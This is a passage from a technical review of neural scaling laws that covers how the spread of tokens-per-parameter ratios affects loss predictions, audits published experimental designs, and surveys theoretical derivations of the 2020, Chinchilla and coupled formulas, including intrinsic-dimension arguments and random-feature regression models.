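Kricheli and colleagues tested whether the spread of tokens-per-parameter ratios affects predictions by training about 1,900 models, with 5 to 77 million parameters, on five collections of English text. They compared two ways of choosing runs. One used 12 ratios from 1 to 5. The other paired ten model sizes with 12 dataset sizes in a grid, giving ratios from below 1 to about 55. They fitted four formulas to each set of runs, including the additive law and the 2020 formula, and used them to predict losses for larger models and datasets.

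The grid gave the better predictions in 97.3 percent of 1,500 comparisons. It reduced the typical error from 0.237 to 0.156 nats, even though the fan's runs were easier to fit. The two designs also led to incompatible advice. For Wikipedia text after three epochs, the additive law fitted to the fan implies that the best model size grows as C^0.36, while the grid implies C^0.68. (Neither should be taken as an estimate for large models, and the grid's fit put the floor at zero.)

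The 97.3 percent figure overstates the evidence because the 1,500 comparisons are not independent. They come from 50 combinations of text, formula and epoch, each fitted 30 times from different starting values, and they share the same training runs. The grid still had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations, which is convincing for this setting. Part of its advantage may come from covering a wider area than the fan, since it won 72 percent of comparisons on held-out runs along the fan's lines and 99 percent on other held-out runs.

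The theory also does not fully explain this result. The proof that a spread-out design predicts better only covers comparisons with a design that uses a single ratio, and the fan uses 12. When the group compared smaller designs with equal numbers of runs, the win rate fell to 69 percent for the additive law and 81 percent for the 2020 formula. They found that the extra uncertainty in the constants could not alone explain those wins.

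Results from larger models are mixed. Kricheli and colleagues reanalysed 984 fully trained runs from five public collections, with models of up to 16 billion parameters. Subsets of runs with widely spread ratios beat subsets with similar ratios in only 47 percent of comparisons, no better than chance. The benefit grew with the difference in spread between the subsets, but this trend was too weak to distinguish from zero when the group added five collections of losses recorded during training. There are good mathematical reasons to cover a wide range of ratios, but how much this improves forecasts for large models remains uncertain.

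### Thirteen of 24 published designs fail

Kricheli and colleagues also applied the test to earlier studies. From 206 candidate papers, they found 24 that fit a joint formula for parameters and data and whose ratios they could recover. Eleven passed and 13 failed, three of them because they used only one ratio.

The experiments behind the two best-known formulas pass this test. The 38 runs that Kricheli's group read from a plot in the 2020 paper range from 0.03 to 56,000 unique tokens per parameter, and the recovered Chinchilla runs range from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter. Experiments that pass can still yield wrong constants if the fit is faulty, as the first fit to the Chinchilla runs was.

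Runs that fail the test can still give accurate forecasts. The OLMo team, which develops a family of open language models, used runs at four ratios between 20 and 200 tokens per parameter, and these fail the test. The team still predicted the loss of two larger models on benchmark questions to within 7 percent, at ratios of 385 and 571. The MiniCPM team, which develops another family, recommended 192 tokens per parameter based on runs at ratios of 10 to 60. That recommendation depends on separating the parameter and data terms, so it is much less secure than the OLMo forecast.

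The clearest failure comes from DataDecide, a set of models all trained at 100 tokens per parameter. When a five-constant joint formula was fitted to the smaller models, its predictions for one-billion-parameter models were off by 231 percent on average, compared with 6.5 percent for a simple law in compute. Runs at a single ratio can support only a formula in one variable, which works well as long as the larger model keeps that ratio.

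The count of 13 failures depends on conventions. Using β = 0.28 for every study, instead of each paper's own exponent, would lower it to ten, and weighting the runs as the underlying proof requires would raise it to 15. Most of the failing designs miss the target by less than a factor of four, which makes their separate coefficients doubtful but does not invalidate the whole fit.

### The 2020 formula is easier to determine but not more accurate

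If the number of training tokens per parameter is fixed, a model ten times as large has a parameter term 5.5 times smaller and a data term ten times smaller inside the brackets of the 2020 formula. The ratio of the parameter term to the data term therefore rises by 83 percent. The ratio of the corresponding Chinchilla terms changes by only 13 percent with the original exponents and by 4 percent with the refitted ones. Runs with the same number of tokens per parameter therefore contain much more information about N_c and D_c than about the Chinchilla coefficients A and B.

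Kricheli and colleagues put all the constants on a common scale and calculate the condition number for all of them at once. For runs at one ratio, it is about 4.5 × 10^8 for the 2020 formula and 1.3 × 10^14 for the additive law, roughly 300,000 times as large. The 2020 formula also has one fewer constant and no floor to estimate.

Reliably fitted constants do not help if the formula has the wrong shape. When fitted to the fan, the 2020 formula explained 50 percent of the variance among held-out runs away from the fan, compared with 78 percent for the additive law. Noise in the training losses should have caused errors of about 0.05 nats in each formula, but the actual errors were 0.37 nats for the 2020 formula and 0.24 for the additive law. Most of the 2020 formula's error was therefore bias, a systematic gap between the formula and the losses that more runs of the same kind would not remove.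 In a few of the fits, the optimizer had also left N_c and D_c at their starting values.

However, the comparison was not a fair test of the original formula. Kricheli's group counted embeddings in N, which matters a lot for models this small with a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens. They also used the training loss after each epoch instead of the best test loss. Their result shows that good conditioning and accuracy are separate properties, but it is weak evidence of how well the formula works in the setting it was designed for.

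Fixing the exponent on D at 1 helps the fit distinguish the formula's two terms, but biases the results wherever the true exponent is different. The coupled law fits this exponent instead, which removes that bias but requires more varied training runs.

### How far small models can forecast

Covering a wide range of ratios takes much less compute with small models, but the forecast must then extrapolate further. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that the effect of an error in the exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance from the measured runs. If the fit is exact at the largest measured scale but its exponent is off by 0.01, the predicted reducible loss is off by 2.3 percent at ten times that scale and by 7.2 percent at a thousand times. Estimating the irreducible loss as well adds uncertainty.

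Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer found that fits were unreliable when based on models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, traced much of this unreliability to poor tuning. They fitted the additive law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. At each size they tried random combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the best. With four combinations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, a law was visible but extrapolated poorly. They got an accurate law only with 256.

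Small models need thorough tuning because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, about 8 percent of the combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28 percent at 134 million. Equally light tuning at every size therefore overstates the losses of the smallest models most, which distorts the fitted exponents. Tuning small models thoroughly takes relatively little compute. If data grow in proportion to parameters, one run of a billion-parameter model uses as much compute as about 65,000 runs at 4 million parameters.

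Extrapolation remained limited even with tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times to independent samples, each with 128 runs at four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because the estimated loss floor varied widely between samples. Far beyond the measured range, the reducible loss becomes small, so forecasts differ mainly in their estimates of the floor.

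Lourie's group ran into this difficulty when they compared two versions of the transformer, one with its normalization layers (which keep the numbers inside the network at a steady scale) before each main operation and one with them after. Within the measured range, models with normalization before each operation improved faster with size. When the group fitted a separate floor for each version, the models with normalization after each operation appeared to overtake the others at sizes beyond those tested. When they fitted one shared floor, the models with normalization before each operation stayed ahead. The group chose normalization before each operation because of the results within the measured range and because those models were easier to tune.

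## Theoretical models that produce the formula

Several formulas can fit the same training runs about equally well but give different forecasts. Another way to choose between them would be to derive a formula from the properties of text and neural networks. There is no accepted derivation for transformers, but theorists have solved simpler learning problems, and the solution to one of them has almost the same form as the 2020 formula.

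### Sampling error and the 1/D term

Bahri, Dyer, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, distinguished two ways in which a shortage of data raises the loss. In the variance-limited case, a model of fixed size trains on more and more examples, and its loss approaches the value it would have with unlimited data. The remaining excess comes from the random choice of examples, since a different sample would have produced a slightly different model. In the resolution-limited case, the model is so large that only the amount of data limits it, and the loss depends on how finely the examples cover the range of possible inputs.

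Kaplan and colleagues had already argued that the variance of a random sample should make the variance-limited excess fall as 1/D. The training loss typically deviates from the loss on all possible data by an amount proportional to 1/√D. These deviations are positive as often as negative, so their direct effects on the test loss cancel when averaged over many random training sets. The remaining effect is proportional to the square of the deviations, and hence to 1/D. Bahri and colleagues expected the result to hold for training in random batches but did not prove it.

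They tested it on small image classifiers, most with three layers of 8 units and all with far fewer parameters than training examples. As the training set grew, the excess loss fell with an exponent close to 1 for every dataset, network type and loss function they tried. This supports the 1/D principle behind the 2020 formula, but in a setting chosen to suit the argument, where each training step used the whole dataset and each result was an average over 20 random subsets.

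A similar argument applies to model size. As a network gets wider, its predictions approach those of an infinitely wide network, and the excess loss falls as 1/width. The number of parameters, N, grows roughly as the square of the width, so the excess loss falls as N^−0.5. In linear models, the excess loss falls as 1/N. The 2020 formula gives N^−0.74 for a fixed dataset, which matches neither rate. The formula therefore agrees with the variance argument for data but not for parameters.

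The additive law has the same exponent on D whether the model's size is fixed or unlimited. The 2020 formula and the coupled law with k below 1 have a larger exponent when the size is fixed, so they can describe both kinds of error.

### Exponents from the dimension of the data

In the resolution-limited case, the exponent depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, d, which is the number of independent directions in which the data vary in ways that matter for the task. Images with thousands of pixels may vary in far fewer such directions.

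Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, linked it to the exponent on N with a simple picture. Suppose a model approximates a smooth function on a d-dimensional cube by cutting the cube into N small cells and using a separate linear function in each. The cells have sides of length s = N^(−1/d). A linear function misses the curvature inside a cell, which causes an error proportional to s², so the squared error is

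L ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d).

Many networks compute functions made of linear pieces. If each piece covers one cell of a d-dimensional data space, halving the side of each cell takes 2^d times as many parameters and cuts the reducible loss by a factor of 16, so the exponent α is about 4/d. The exponent is the same for cross-entropy as for squared error, because the KL divergence grows as the square of small errors in the probabilities, but cross-entropy falls toward the entropy of the data instead of zero. A high dimension gives a small exponent and a power law that can continue over a huge range of sizes.

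The exponent can be larger than 4/d if the function has a simple structure. Sharma and Kaplan showed this with the sum of two functions, one depending on three inputs and the other on six. The intrinsic dimension was about the sum of the two functions' dimensions, but the exponent depended only on the larger dimension, because a network can learn the two functions separately.

Their main test used random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate each teacher, and estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points in the students' last hidden layer. The estimates agreed well with 4/α. Bahri and colleagues found the same relation for the exponent on dataset size in such artificial tasks, but it was less clear on standard image datasets.

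The evidence for language is weak. If the exponent equals 4/d, an exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in the smallest GPT-2 model. Their measurement is consistent with 4/d being a lower bound on the exponent, but they had hoped the two would be equal. Their method is also less reliable above about 20 dimensions, and it gave a dimension of only about 7 when all the points came from a single passage of 1,024 tokens.

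The formula's lack of an irreducible-loss term makes the comparison worse. The theory describes how the loss approaches the entropy, so it applies to the exponent of the reducible loss, but 0.076 comes from a fit to the total loss. The refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 would imply a dimension of about 11, and the parameter curves from the coupled fits would imply a dimension of 17 to 31.

Other theories replace the 4 with a 2. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses d = 2/α, which gives a dimension of about 5.7 for the Chinchilla exponent and 26 for the 2020 one. It attributes the difference to large models that Kaplan's group trained on too little data, but leaving out the loss floor would have a similar effect. *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024) derives exponents of 2/d for parameters and 2/(2+d)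 for data. This always makes the data exponent smaller than the parameter exponent, but in the 2020 fit it is larger (0.103 against 0.076). A link between dimension and exponent is plausible, but it does not yet predict the exponent for language, and it does not explain how shortages of parameters and data combine.

### A regression problem with power-law data

Maloney and colleagues constructed a learning problem in which parameters and data are both limited. Each data point has M hidden features, which are random numbers. Their variances follow a power law, with the variance of feature i proportional to 1/i^(1+α). The correct answer for each data point is a weighted sum of all M features, with random weights.

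The model receives N random mixtures of the features, not the features themselves, and uses linear regression on T training samples to find the N weights that best predict the answers. N therefore represents the model's size, and T corresponds to D in the 2020 formula because every sample is unique.

The group chose a power law because they found one in real data. The variance of small photographs and of word vectors from Wikipedia text, measured along independent directions, followed an approximate power law from about the tenth direction onward. A nonlinear network layer extended this power law, up to a limit set by the smaller of the number of features and the number of samples. The linear model has the same property because it starts from a very large number of hidden features.

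The power law in the variances leads directly to one in the loss. A model that captures the n largest features misses the variance of all the rest, which is about

1/(n+1)^(1+α) + 1/(n+2)^(1+α) + … ≈ 1/(α × n^α).

The number of features that the model can capture depends on whichever of N and T is smaller. Without regularization, and with N and T both large but far below M, Maloney and colleagues derived the average test loss

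L = L_0 × N^−α / (1 − N/T) for N < T,

with N and T exchanged when N is larger. If T is much larger than N, the denominator is close to 1 and the loss depends only on N. Expanding the denominator gives

L = L_0 × N^−α × (1 + N/T + N²/T² + …),

a series in whole powers of 1/T that begins with 1/T. Kaplan and colleagues had required exactly this of their formula, on grounds they called speculative.

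At N = T the denominator is zero and the loss is infinite, an extreme case of double descent. The features that the model cannot represent act like random noise, and fitting that noise exactly requires enormous weights. A penalty on large weights, known as ridge regularization, removes the peak. The table shows the effect for α = 1 and 400 samples, with the loss in units of L_0/1,000:

| N | No regularization | Best regularization |
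|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.3 | 12.5 |
| 200 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| 360 | 27.8 | 5.3 |
| 400 | Infinite | 5.0 |
| 800 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| 4,000 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The values in the last column come from the formula

L = L_0 × (1/N + 1/T)^α.

This is the 2020 formula with α_N = α_D and N_c = D_c. Maloney and colleagues derived L_0 and the behaviour when N and T are far apart, but took the shape in between from the 2020 formula. They simulated the regression with many penalty strengths, kept the lowest loss for each N and T, and found that the formula described these losses well.

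The group also estimated the intrinsic dimension of their artificial data from distances between neighbours. The estimate was about 12/α and did not depend on M. Dimension is therefore inversely related to the exponent in this model, as in the theory of intrinsic dimension, but with a factor of 12 instead of 4.

### Zhang's solution with regularization

Zhang (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory*, solved the same model for any penalty strength. With the best penalty, the loss is L_0 × (1/N + 1/T)^α times a correction factor that depends on α and the ratio of N to T. The factor equals 1 when α = 1 and approaches 1 when N is much larger or much smaller than T.

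The correction is largest at N = T, where shortages of parameters and data matter equally. The table compares the loss at that point with the loss if only one of the two were limited, calculated from Zhang's approximate formula for M much larger than N and T:

| α | Increase, simple formula | Increase, Zhang's solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 55% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 300% | 187% |

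Under an additive law, the combined effect of the two shortages on loss is always 100 percent of the sum of their separate effects. This model gives an additive law when α = 1. When α is below 1, the combined effect is smaller than the sum, as in the 2020 formula, and when α is above 1, it is larger. The measured exponents for language are far below 1, so the model supports a coupled formula over an additive one.

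The size of the interaction is also about right. In the coupled fits to language models, the separate curves for parameters and data have exponents between 0.13 and 0.23. For α in that range, Zhang's solution gives an increase of 18 to 29 percent. The fitted values of k, from 0.31 to 0.45, correspond to increases of 24 to 37 percent. This overlap is encouraging because the model has no constant that sets the strength of the interaction, but it concerns only one point on the curve. With plenty of data, the model's excess loss falls as 1/T, faster than in the fits, where the exponents on D are only 0.35 to 0.63.

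The simple formula is least accurate when the exponent α is small. In Zhang's solution, when T is much larger than N, the loss exceeds its unlimited-data value by a fraction N/T for any α. The simple formula gives α × N/T, which is one fifth as large at α = 0.2.

Zhang also calculated the best strength for the penalty and found that it changes with N and T except when α = 1. A penalty that is too weak does little harm unless N and T are close. If transformers behave similarly, a fixed setting such as the 10 percent dropout in Kaplan et al. (2020) would distort the losses most where parameters and data are about equally scarce. The additive and coupled laws also differ most there.

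Unlike the 2020 formula, the model requires equal exponents for parameters and data, because exchanging N and T leaves its loss unchanged. The best policy is then to increase both in proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended for language models. The model therefore cannot explain the 2020 formula's unequal exponents of 0.076 and 0.103, or the rule that the data needed grows as N^0.74. The sparse-feature model of Sous and Winer does give unequal exponents, but its loss has the sharp peak that regularization would have to remove.

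### When the hidden features run out

The formulas so far assume that M is much larger than N and T. For simulations in which N came closer to M, Maloney and colleagues found a better fit with

L = L_0 × [(1/N + 1/T)^α − (1/M)^α].

The extra term follows from the earlier sum. If there are only M features, a model that captures n of them misses the variance of features n + 1 to M, so the sum ends at M instead of continuing to infinity.

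This correction matters at much smaller N and T when the exponent is small. If N and T are both a thousandth of M, the extra term lowers the loss by 0.05 percent with α = 1. With α = 0.2, it lowers the loss by 22 percent, if the formula still holds for such a small exponent. The term would be hard to notice in a fit to real models, because it is a constant and would only lower the estimated floor.

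Once N and T both exceed M, the power law ends. If the training answers contain no noise, the model can recover the rule behind them exactly and its loss drops to zero. If they contain independent random noise, the excess loss falls as 1/T, whatever the value of α. For exponents below 1, such as those for language, the loss would then fall faster with additional data than it did under the power law. The group doubted that independent noise describes text well, where the "answer" is the next token. They suggested fitting the corrected formula to larger language models to estimate M.

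### Derivations from 2025 and 2026

The additive law also has a derivation, in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), which starts from a mathematical description of the dependencies in the training data, averaged over the data's mix of tasks. The rate at which these dependencies weaken, from the strongest to the faintest, determines the exponents, and the floor is the entropy of the output given the input. The paper identifies the data exponent, the parameter exponent and the floor in turn, and arrives at a sum of three terms, with the Chinchilla formula as a special case.

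Other recent work derives only one of the separate curves, or limits on how fast the loss can fall. The most successful for language is *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues. It predicts the exponent for limited data from two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. With no adjustable constants, the prediction closely matched the exponents of GPT-2- and LLaMA-style models that the group trained on simple stories and Wikipedia text. This result is much stronger evidence about language than the dimension estimates, but it covers only how loss depends on data.

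*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) also begins with the statistics of text. It starts from Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, and derives neural scaling through a chain of further regularities. The derivation gives lower bounds on the rates of improvement with data, model size and compute, rather than exact exponents.

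### Why rates cannot settle the shape

Many theorems about learning give the loss only up to a constant factor. They may state, for example, that it is "of order" N^−α + D^−β. This is enough to find the exponents, but it cannot show whether the loss is additive or coupled. Let a and b again be the reducible losses from a shortage of parameters alone and of data alone. For any k between 0 and 1,

max(a, b) ≤ (a^(1/k) + b^(1/k))^k ≤ a + b ≤ 2 × max(a, b).

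The coupled law therefore lies between the larger of the two losses and their sum, which differ by at most a factor of 2. The additive and coupled laws differ by at most a factor of 2^(1−k). A theorem that holds only up to constant factors is consistent with the larger loss, the additive law and the coupled law.

Growing N and D together does not distinguish the sum, the maximum and the coupled law. If a falls as C^−0.2 and b as C^−0.3 along some path of increasing compute C, all three fall as C^−0.2 in the long run. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) derives results of this type for a regression in which one model learns from another's answers. The overall exponent is the smallest of the exponents for the separate sources of error. The two main theorems of Bahri and colleagues are even less useful for distinguishing the three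 forms, because each gives only an upper bound on the loss with one resource unlimited.

To choose between the shapes, we need a formula that is accurate, including its constants, when the shortages of parameters and data are about equal. Zhang's solution meets this requirement, but it is for linear regression.

### From linear regression to transformers

The most important difference is that the regression model cannot learn features. Its N mixtures are random and fixed, while a transformer adjusts its features during training. Zhang compares the model to an infinitely wide network, which does not learn features either. In that limit, each parameter acts like one fixed feature, which justifies treating the number of features as the number of parameters. The model shows that power laws and the 2020 shape can arise without feature learning, though they may arise differently in transformers.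 Bahri and colleagues found that the loss improved noticeably faster with scale when networks used trained features instead of random ones, so learning probably changes at least the exponents.

Training is also much simpler in the model, because linear regression finds the best weights directly, with no learning rate, batch size or limit on compute. The results therefore apply to the setting of the 2020 formula, but not directly to the single-pass runs behind the Chinchilla and most coupled fits, where training may stop long before the language model has learned all it could from its data. The regression also uses squared error and, in its basic version, has no noise and no floor, whereas language models have a cross-entropy loss with a floor.
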